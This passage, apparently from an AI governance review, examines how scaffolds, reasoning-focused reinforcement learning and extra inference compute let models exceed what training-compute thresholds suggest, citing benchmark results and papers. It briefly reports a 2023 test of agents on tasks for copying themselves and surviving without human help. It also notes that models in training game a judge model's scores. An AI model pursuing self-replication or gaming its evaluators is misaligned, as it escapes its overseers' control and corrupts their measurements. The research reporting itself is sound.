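| Retrieval: looking up similar text in a database | 43 on one text-prediction dataset, almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
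| Few-shot prompting: adding solved examples to the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| AlphaCode: choosing among thousands of programs | About 6 on a coding benchmark | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
| InstructGPT: training on instructions and human preferences | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | About the same |

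Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative in aggregate. The WebGPT figure, for example, measures the value of extra human demonstrations of browsing rather than the value of having a browser. It comes from giving the model eight times as many demonstrations, which helped more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters.

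The estimates of added compute are more certain than the estimates of the gains, because they follow from the amount of fine-tuning data and the number of answers generated. None of the one-off additions of compute would push a model over a legal threshold unless it was already just below it.

### One model in different scaffolds

By 2025, developers routinely sold models that could use tools and work in a loop, so researchers began asking how much a model's performance depends on its scaffold, and several compared scaffolds on software and research tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in open-source programs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tested models both in SWE-agent,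 a scaffold for software work, and in a general-purpose scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is about CORE-Bench, which requires a model to reproduce published research results from the original code.

| Model | Tests | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | HAL | 12% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL | 34% | 68% |
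| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 82.1% | 82.1% |

The larger differences between scaffolds exceed those between competing models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they all used the same scaffold. The choice of scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 got the same score with both scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Someone who could choose the right scaffold for each task would therefore get a higher score than with either scaffold alone.

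Starace (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registering hypotheses in advance and running five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of web research, file reading and reasoning. The first scaffold was the standard loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

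The 28-point difference excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, which mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. The standard loop also had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. Chance alone would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores.

Chance matters even more in small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on 15 simulated customer-service tasks, changing the scaffold changed one model's result by up to four tasks, but rerunning another model without any changes moved its result by two.

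The effect also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, although the lower figure had wide uncertainty.

None of these comparisons includes a series of plain models that differ only in training compute, so their results can't be converted into a CEG.

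### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The same limitation applies to the best-known result of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, and its score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but it scored only 70.3% in the standard scaffold. The gap was even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5%, but 49.8% in the standard scaffold.

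The two setups differ in what information the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

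Unlike LATS or a verifier, the adapted setup also saved compute. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup and cost about $26,000 to run, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted setup, it scored 98.6% for about $17,000. On the games it solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens in the adapted one, presumably because it didn't have to work out the rules again after every move.

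OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses them in its own products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the two setups serve different purposes. The adapted score is more relevant for judging what a model above or below a legal threshold can do in practice, since it is closer to what customers get. On this view, the extra 30 points come more from removing a restriction on GPT-6.2 Astra than from improving the model.

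A more elaborate scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score much further, to 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the parameters unchanged. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They ran any game that scored below 80 a second time, at higher effort, and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while building the scaffold, so the gain on unseen games might be smaller.

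### Whether later models absorb the gains

A scaffold's advantage can disappear when developers train the next model to do the same thing without it. Chain-of-thought prompting lost its advantage this way, since reasoning models are now trained to write out their working without being prompted.

Software scaffolds show some signs of the same change. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports a 20-point range across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. A model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. The best scaffold left 30% fewer tasks unsolved than the worst for the older model, and 16% fewer for the newer ones. The newer range covers fewer scaffolds and combines two models, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A clearer sign is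 that mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python, came within a point of a far more complex system when both used Opus 4.5.

Starace, by contrast, found that among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. However, he had switched off the models' reasoning modes, and a model that can reason at length may need a separate planner less.

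The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how both findings could be right. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup in September 2026, well above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached in July with the better memory. The newer model therefore passed that level without the better memory, even though its games seem to have been harder. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on them, compared with 13.3% on the public ones. But a better memory still added more than 35 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it also wrote models of the games, search algorithms and planners on its own, much as Zeng and colleagues had instructed earlier models to do.

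Training can also make a model more dependent on a particular scaffold. *AgencyBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on ten scenarios and found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's scaffold. Two open models from other companies also did better in Anthropic's software, GLM-4.6 by 10.6% and MiniMax-M2 by 8.6%, perhaps because their developers had trained them to work with it.

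Some gains from tools can't be trained into a model. Developers can train a model to plan, check its work and keep good notes, but it will always need tools to get today's news, read a private database or run a program it has just written.

### Improvements after release

Anyone with access to a model can add tools and scaffolds to it without changing its training-compute total. A scaffold alone also can't bring an outside company over the one-third mark in the EU's test for modified models.

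Outsiders have repeatedly added tools and scaffolds to existing models. In April 2023, AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out, was the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2026, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, reported a score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16%. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the first of that year's interim prizes for ARC-AGI-3 went to Tufa Labs, which had given a small open model a live Python environment.

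The cost of compute is no obstacle to using these enhancements. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and some of the enhancements in their survey took less than 0.01% of the original training compute. At that rate, the compute to fine-tune a model like GPT-4 would cost less than $5,000. The survey left out labor costs, which are usually the main expense for a scaffold.

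How much outsiders can do depends on their access. Customers who use a model over the internet can add scaffolds, search tools and verifiers, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut off their access. Anyone who has the model's parameters, whether published or stolen, can also fine-tune it, and nobody can recall those copies. The model's abilities may then keep growing for years as techniques improve. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate, but concluded that there was too little data and that only new experiments could answer the question.

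A scaffold can add only so much to a weak model, and many enhancements work only once a model is large enough. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on tasks that an AI system would have to complete to copy itself and survive without human help. The agents could generally find a password in a set of files, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet. Agents built on later models have gone far beyond that, so a test with the scaffolds available at release can underestimate what people will later get from the same model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures that start before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

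## How much does reinforcement-learned reasoning add?

Unlike tools and scaffolds, reasoning training changes a model's parameters. It also leads the model to use far more compute on each answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The main public estimate is that reasoning training improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as ten times more pretraining would have, while adding less than 20% to training compute. Researchers disagree about how much of that gain comes from the training and how much from the longer answers, and about whether the training teaches a model anything new.

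### How a reasoning model learns

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned a base model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero without showing it any human-written reasoning. The training repeats five steps:

1. The software gives the model a question with an answer that a program can check, such as a competition problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests. The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer but doesn't tell it how to reason.
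2. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for following the format.
4. The software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the 16.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

DeepSeek used 32 questions at a time and repeated the cycle 10,400 times, so the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. The strength of each adjustment depends on the attempt's "advantage":

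A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be 3.9, so the method strongly reinforces rare successes. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so this kind of training needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

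R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens for some problems, although the reward did not favour length. Presumably, attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach succeeded more often, so training made such behaviour more common. At one point, the model began using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered earlier steps. When the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt late in training, both accuracy and length jumped. Over the whole run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%.

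The method depends on reliable checks. Guo and colleagues did not use a second model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find ways to score highly with such a judge without doing the task well. For writing and other work that no simple program can check, they relied on human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of RL. They also did little RL on software engineering, where each test took a long time, and the finished R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model.

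### The tenfold estimate

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from reasoning. They used the sigmoid method described earlier, with OpenAI's GPT models as the reference family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort) had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 over GPT-4o.

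Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, and on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates were between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. They thought this gain was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer architecture, at least on these benchmarks.

They also thought the reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their plain counterparts. Including an extra 20% lowers the ratio from 10 to 10/1.2, or about 8. For example, a developer could pretrain a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 20% for reasoning training, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's upper threshold. If the tenfold figure held, the model's performance on these benchmarks would match that of a plain model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

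The estimate depends on guesses about which models share a base model. Ho and Berg assumed that o1 and o3 were both built on GPT-4o, but they considered it quite possible that o3 was built on the newer GPT-4.1. In that case, some of o3's apparent gain from reasoning would come from a better base model.

For a second model family, they compared the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". They treated the newer model as the older one plus reasoning training, partly because Anthropic had called it an "upgraded version" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives this some support, quoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that most of the improvements in "3.6/3.7" came from post-training (3.6 is an informal name for the October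 version). But post-training includes more than reasoning training, so the comparison may still credit reasoning with gains from other post-training.

The Claude estimates were also between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. They varied with the benchmark and with the number of tokens the model could use. With the largest thinking budget, 64,000 tokens, the CEG was four times higher on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

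### Where reasoning helps little

Ho and Berg also compared pairs of plain and reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had results. The reasoning models did no better on average on about 10% of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. The tests with little or no gain included GeoBench, which involves guessing where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had likewise found little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

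This is probably because developers can train reasoning most easily on tasks with checkable answers. That explanation doesn't fit every case, since reasoning models also beat GPT-4.5, a larger plain model known for its writing, on a test of open-ended answers. Benchmark designers also prefer checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates the share of ordinary work that gains little from reasoning.

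Newer models show a similar pattern. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, estimates a model's ability separately at each thinking budget. Raising the budget from medium to high increased models' estimated ability by 0.26 on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial tasks. A model can't work out a fact it never learned, so training compute should remain a better guide to performance on tasks that depend on broad knowledge than on mathematics or programming.

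### Later evidence on the size of the gain

The tenfold figure describes the first year of reasoning models, and no newer public estimate has replaced it. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still listed it as the estimate for reasoning. Ho explained there that developers publish too little about post-training compute to calculate a reliable trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's studies up to September 2026, contains no later estimate of the gain from reasoning.

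The closest update uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year overall, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning. The gap suggests that the advantage of reasoning has grown since o1, but it can't be read as a CEG. Developers now put most of their effort into reasoning models, so other models have probably improved more slowly than they would have otherwise. The timing is also imprecise, since *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

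### Better parameters or longer answers?

A reasoning model has different parameters from its base model and writes much more before answering. Ho and Berg used Claude models to estimate how much each difference contributes to the gain in performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking has the new parameters but still writes fairly short output, so they attributed its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training, and the further gain from extended thinking to longer output. They found the two contributions roughly equal. Because these gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

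Ho and Berg acknowledge a flaw in this division. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used and extended the trend down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The newer model's lead at that length is due to training alone, and the rest of the gain came from using more tokens, up to about 30 times as many on MATH Level 5.

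| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's straight trend lines can't continue indefinitely, because a score can't fall below zero. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the older model scored very low. When he used S-shaped curves instead, training accounted for a larger share of the gain there, but still much less than half. His analysis also covers only one pair of models.

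A rough conversion of Ord's figures into compute suggests that the two analyses are closer than they look. The conversion uses the slopes given earlier for plain scores against compute, which are 12 points per tenfold increase on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. At these slopes, the gains at equal length correspond to CEGs of about 5.6 and 2.3, respectively, compared with 3.2 from Ho and Berg's equal split. These conversions are only approximate, because the same slopes put the total gain at 100 on both benchmarks, at the top of Ho and Berg's range.

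Neither analysis implies that a model without reasoning training would get the same benefit from writing 30 times as much. The training enables the model to use the extra tokens productively, so the effects of the training and the extra tokens can't be fully separated.

The distinction still matters because the developer uses compute only once to produce the gain that stays in the parameters, while users or their provider must supply extra compute for longer answers every time, and no threshold counts that compute. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model gave a billion 500-token answers a day, it would use 10^23 FLOP. Making the answers 30 times as long would raise the daily total to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the model's pretraining compute.

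As with answer selection, the expense hardly limits someone who needs only one good answer. Anyone with a copy of the parameters also gets the ability to use long answers well. Larger RL runs can replace some of the extra tokens, though *How well does RL scale* estimates that ten times as much RL helped only about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

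If RL only brings out what a base model can already do, pretraining still sets the limit on a model's abilities, and training compute remains a reasonable guide to that limit. If RL creates new abilities, a model could keep improving with little further pretraining.

Interconnects argues that post-training mostly "elicits", or draws out, abilities the base model already has. It compares the base model to a Formula 1 car, which a team can make much faster during a season without replacing the chassis or engine. The main evidence is that RL on a few thousand problems can raise mathematics scores more than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions. Training on so few problems seems unlikely to teach a whole subject.

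To test this idea, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while its RL-trained version always solves half of them and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the scores are 2% and 50%. With 128 attempts, they are about 92% and 50%. The RL-trained model is far more useful, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

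In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version solved.

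Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. They also found that during training, one model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

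Distillation gave a different result. A student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had learned approaches that the base model lacked. Distillation therefore expands what a small model can solve more clearly than reinforcement learning does, which makes the gap in how thresholds account for distillation more important.

### The same test on agents

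Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics and code but few records of software agents at work, so post-training might add more on agent tasks than on mathematics or code. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 base models and their post-trained versions on three benchmarks that require a series of tool calls. The base models used a simple scaffold with relaxed formatting rules for those calls.

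The base models again started far behind their post-trained versions but often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the largest Gemma 4 base model solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model solved every time from 0% to 26%, but it also raised the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. Larger base models overtook in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter model needed about three, while the 4-billion-parameter model hadn't caught up after 128.

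Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' thinking mode for the main comparison, to treat all the models alike. The results therefore cover post-training in general, including fine-tuning on examples, but not the long reasoning that accounts for much of the gain Ho and Berg measured.

### Recovering the gain without training

If RL only makes a model's better answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should work just as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by favouring whole solutions that have a high probability under the base model. Their software takes a draft solution, rewrites it from a random point onward, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model. After many rounds, the chance of selecting a solution is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its original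 probability.

This differs from choosing the most likely word at each step. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each. Choosing step by step favours the second opening, because its total probability is 60%. Raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power gives 0.0256 for the first opening and a total of 0.0162 for the second, so the method favours the first, which leads to the most likely solution.

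Without any training, this "power sampling" nearly matched RL on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and beat it on a programming test that the RL had not covered. It needed more compute for each answer, but its results kept improving with more attempts, so it avoided the narrowing found in the pass@k studies.

Power sampling did much less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RL, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling gave the base model no gain over choosing the most likely token at each step. The choice of base model may explain the difference in results. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling improves on simpler ways of favouring likely text only when the base model already suits the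 task.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the RL-trained model side by side. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, the software used the RL-trained model's token. Otherwise, it used the base model's. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL-trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

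The base model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning once another model had chosen a few tokens for it. But it would not have chosen those tokens itself, and accuracy reached only 14.7% when the software used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement. The other model's tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of better choices from that of longer reasoning either.

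### Evidence that RL can add something

A language model can write so many solutions that researchers can't easily tell whether an approach is new to it. Chess has a limited number of legal moves in each position, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study of small models discussed earlier, could track each move's probability before and after RL. The study finds that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, RL sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which helps explain why single-attempt accuracy can rise while pass@k hardly changes.

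Other experiments test whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary RL. Both results suggest that RL can teach a model to combine known steps in new ways, though neither rules out that the base model could have succeeded with enough attempts.

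*OMEGA* (2025) found that RL greatly improved models on separate mathematical skills but often brought little or no gain on problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. Like the pass@k studies, these experiments used modest amounts of RL and models far smaller than the leading ones. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a model solve problems its base model can't.

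The evidence fits a middle position, in which RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, sometimes finds and strengthens very rare ones, and can teach new combinations of familiar steps. Pretraining still matters a great deal after RL. In the chess experiments, a model's prediction error after pretraining closely predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of RL, and a language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Training compute may therefore still be useful for ranking models that receive similar RL, even though it can't show how much better a reasoning model is than a non-reasoning one.

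For the risks that thresholds address, greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. A base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the success, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for an untested laboratory procedure. Small improvements in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.5% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 60% of the time.

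## How far can extra inference compute replace training compute?

A user can spend extra inference compute on a problem in two main ways. One is longer reasoning, in which the model extends a single chain of reasoning, so each step can build on or correct earlier ones. The other is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts and a test, a vote or another model selects one. Longer reasoning works well mainly in models trained with reinforcement learning to use it, and it stops helping when the model keeps returning to the same answer. Repeated sampling works with any model that sometimes succeeds, but it stops helping when the model never solves the remaining problems or when no selection method can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

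Both methods can make up for a smaller training run. By most estimates, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute. Researchers disagree more about how much training compute can be replaced before extra inference compute stops raising the score. That limit matters more for thresholds than the rate of replacement does, because it determines how large a training run a model can match.

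### The 2023 rule of thumb

In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for trading between training compute and inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates of the widest range over which each technique works.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
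|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 orders | 6 orders |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 order | 1.45 orders |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 orders | 1.6 orders |
| Pruning: removing parameters | About 1 order | About 1 order |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 orders | 0.7 orders |

Their rule of thumb is that a technique can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using somewhat more than one order of magnitude more inference compute, or the reverse. For example, with repeated sampling when answers are hard to check, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 28 times the inference compute (10^1.45). Taking more samples can't make up for a larger cut in training compute.

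Extra inference compute can replace more training compute when answers are easy to check. If a program must pass automatic tests, or software can verify a formal proof, a model can keep trying until an attempt passes. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that six more orders of magnitude of inference compute could replace three of training compute on such tasks. Replacing each order of training compute takes two orders of inference compute, a worse rate than for other tasks, but the range is three times as wide. They warned that this estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude, and they expected few economically important tasks to qualify, though they named hacking and chip design as possibilities.

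Combining techniques lets inference compute replace more training compute, though the techniques' gains overlap. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a model given extra inference compute could sometimes match one trained with 100 times the compute. Their work predates reasoning models, and they had no estimate for chains of reasoning because models at the time either used one or didn't, with no way to vary its length smoothly.

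### Ord's formula

In February 2025, Toby Ord applied this exchange to legal thresholds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He proposed a rule of thumb for comparing a model that uses extra inference with one that relies on pretraining alone:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

The 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 that he took from Villalobos and Atkinson and an earlier study. In his example, someone gives a model trained with 10^24 FLOP 10,000 times its usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude:

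24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The result, 10^26.8 or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, is close to Ord's figure of 10^27. On this estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute in the EU's upper threshold would perform like one trained with about 60 times the threshold. The result is sensitive to the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 10^26 FLOP, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10^28.

As with answer selection, the extra compute is small for someone with only a few tasks. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model uses 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. Ten thousand times that is 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the training compute in Ord's example. Ord pointed out that someone could use an even larger multiple on a small number of important tasks.

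The formula is equivalent to adding a term for inference compute I to the straight-line relationship between score and training compute used earlier:

S = a + b × log10(C) + g × log10(I)

Here g is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in inference compute, b is the number gained from a tenfold increase in training compute, and Ord's 0.7 is g/b. Because b and g are constant, the equation has no plateau. Ord acknowledged that many inference techniques do reach plateaus, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it.

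He expected developers to find ways for models to keep improving with more inference compute before their gains level off, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI puzzles. But the two models were also trained differently, so their scores don't show that a single model can benefit from 10,000 times as much inference compute. In his chart, o3's score rose from 76% at the lower compute setting to 88% at the higher one.

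The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), keeps the example but adds that gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. It also concludes that the shift to inference doesn't necessarily require abandoning thresholds, because models with large training runs can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable.

Applying the limits from the 2023 study to Ord's example gives much lower results than the formula alone.

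| Assumption about a 10^24 FLOP model given 10,000 times the inference compute | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|
| Ord's formula, with no plateau | About 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Repeated sampling with expensive checks | 10^25 FLOP |
| Several techniques combined, without cheap checks | About 10^26 FLOP |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checks | About 10^26 FLOP |

Even with cheap checks, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take a millionfold increase in inference compute rather than Ord's 10,000-fold one.

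### A test on public benchmark runs

During a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla looked for these limits in results from current models. His paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), combined public test runs by the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. For each benchmark, he divided the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens generated and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

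In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Later models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores generally peaked at a higher number of tokens. But the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

These plateaus are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the points on a curve come from different models. A flat curve shows that the models that wrote the most weren't the best, but any particular model might still have improved with more tokens.

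Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the runs by training compute. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute generally scored higher. On a plot of training compute against inference tokens, the combinations that give equal scores form a rough L. More of one kind of compute can replace some of the other in the bend of the L, but not along its arms. Ord's formula would instead give straight diagonal lines that never end, so more of one could always replace some of the other.

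On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. At that rate, one order of magnitude of inference compute can replace 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute, almost exactly Ord's 0.7.

The ratio of the token counts is 14.4, however, and log10(14.4) is about 1.2, not 1.4. Perhaps the 1.4 came from misreading a factor of 14. With the corrected figure, an order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training compute, so inference is a slightly better substitute than either author assumed.

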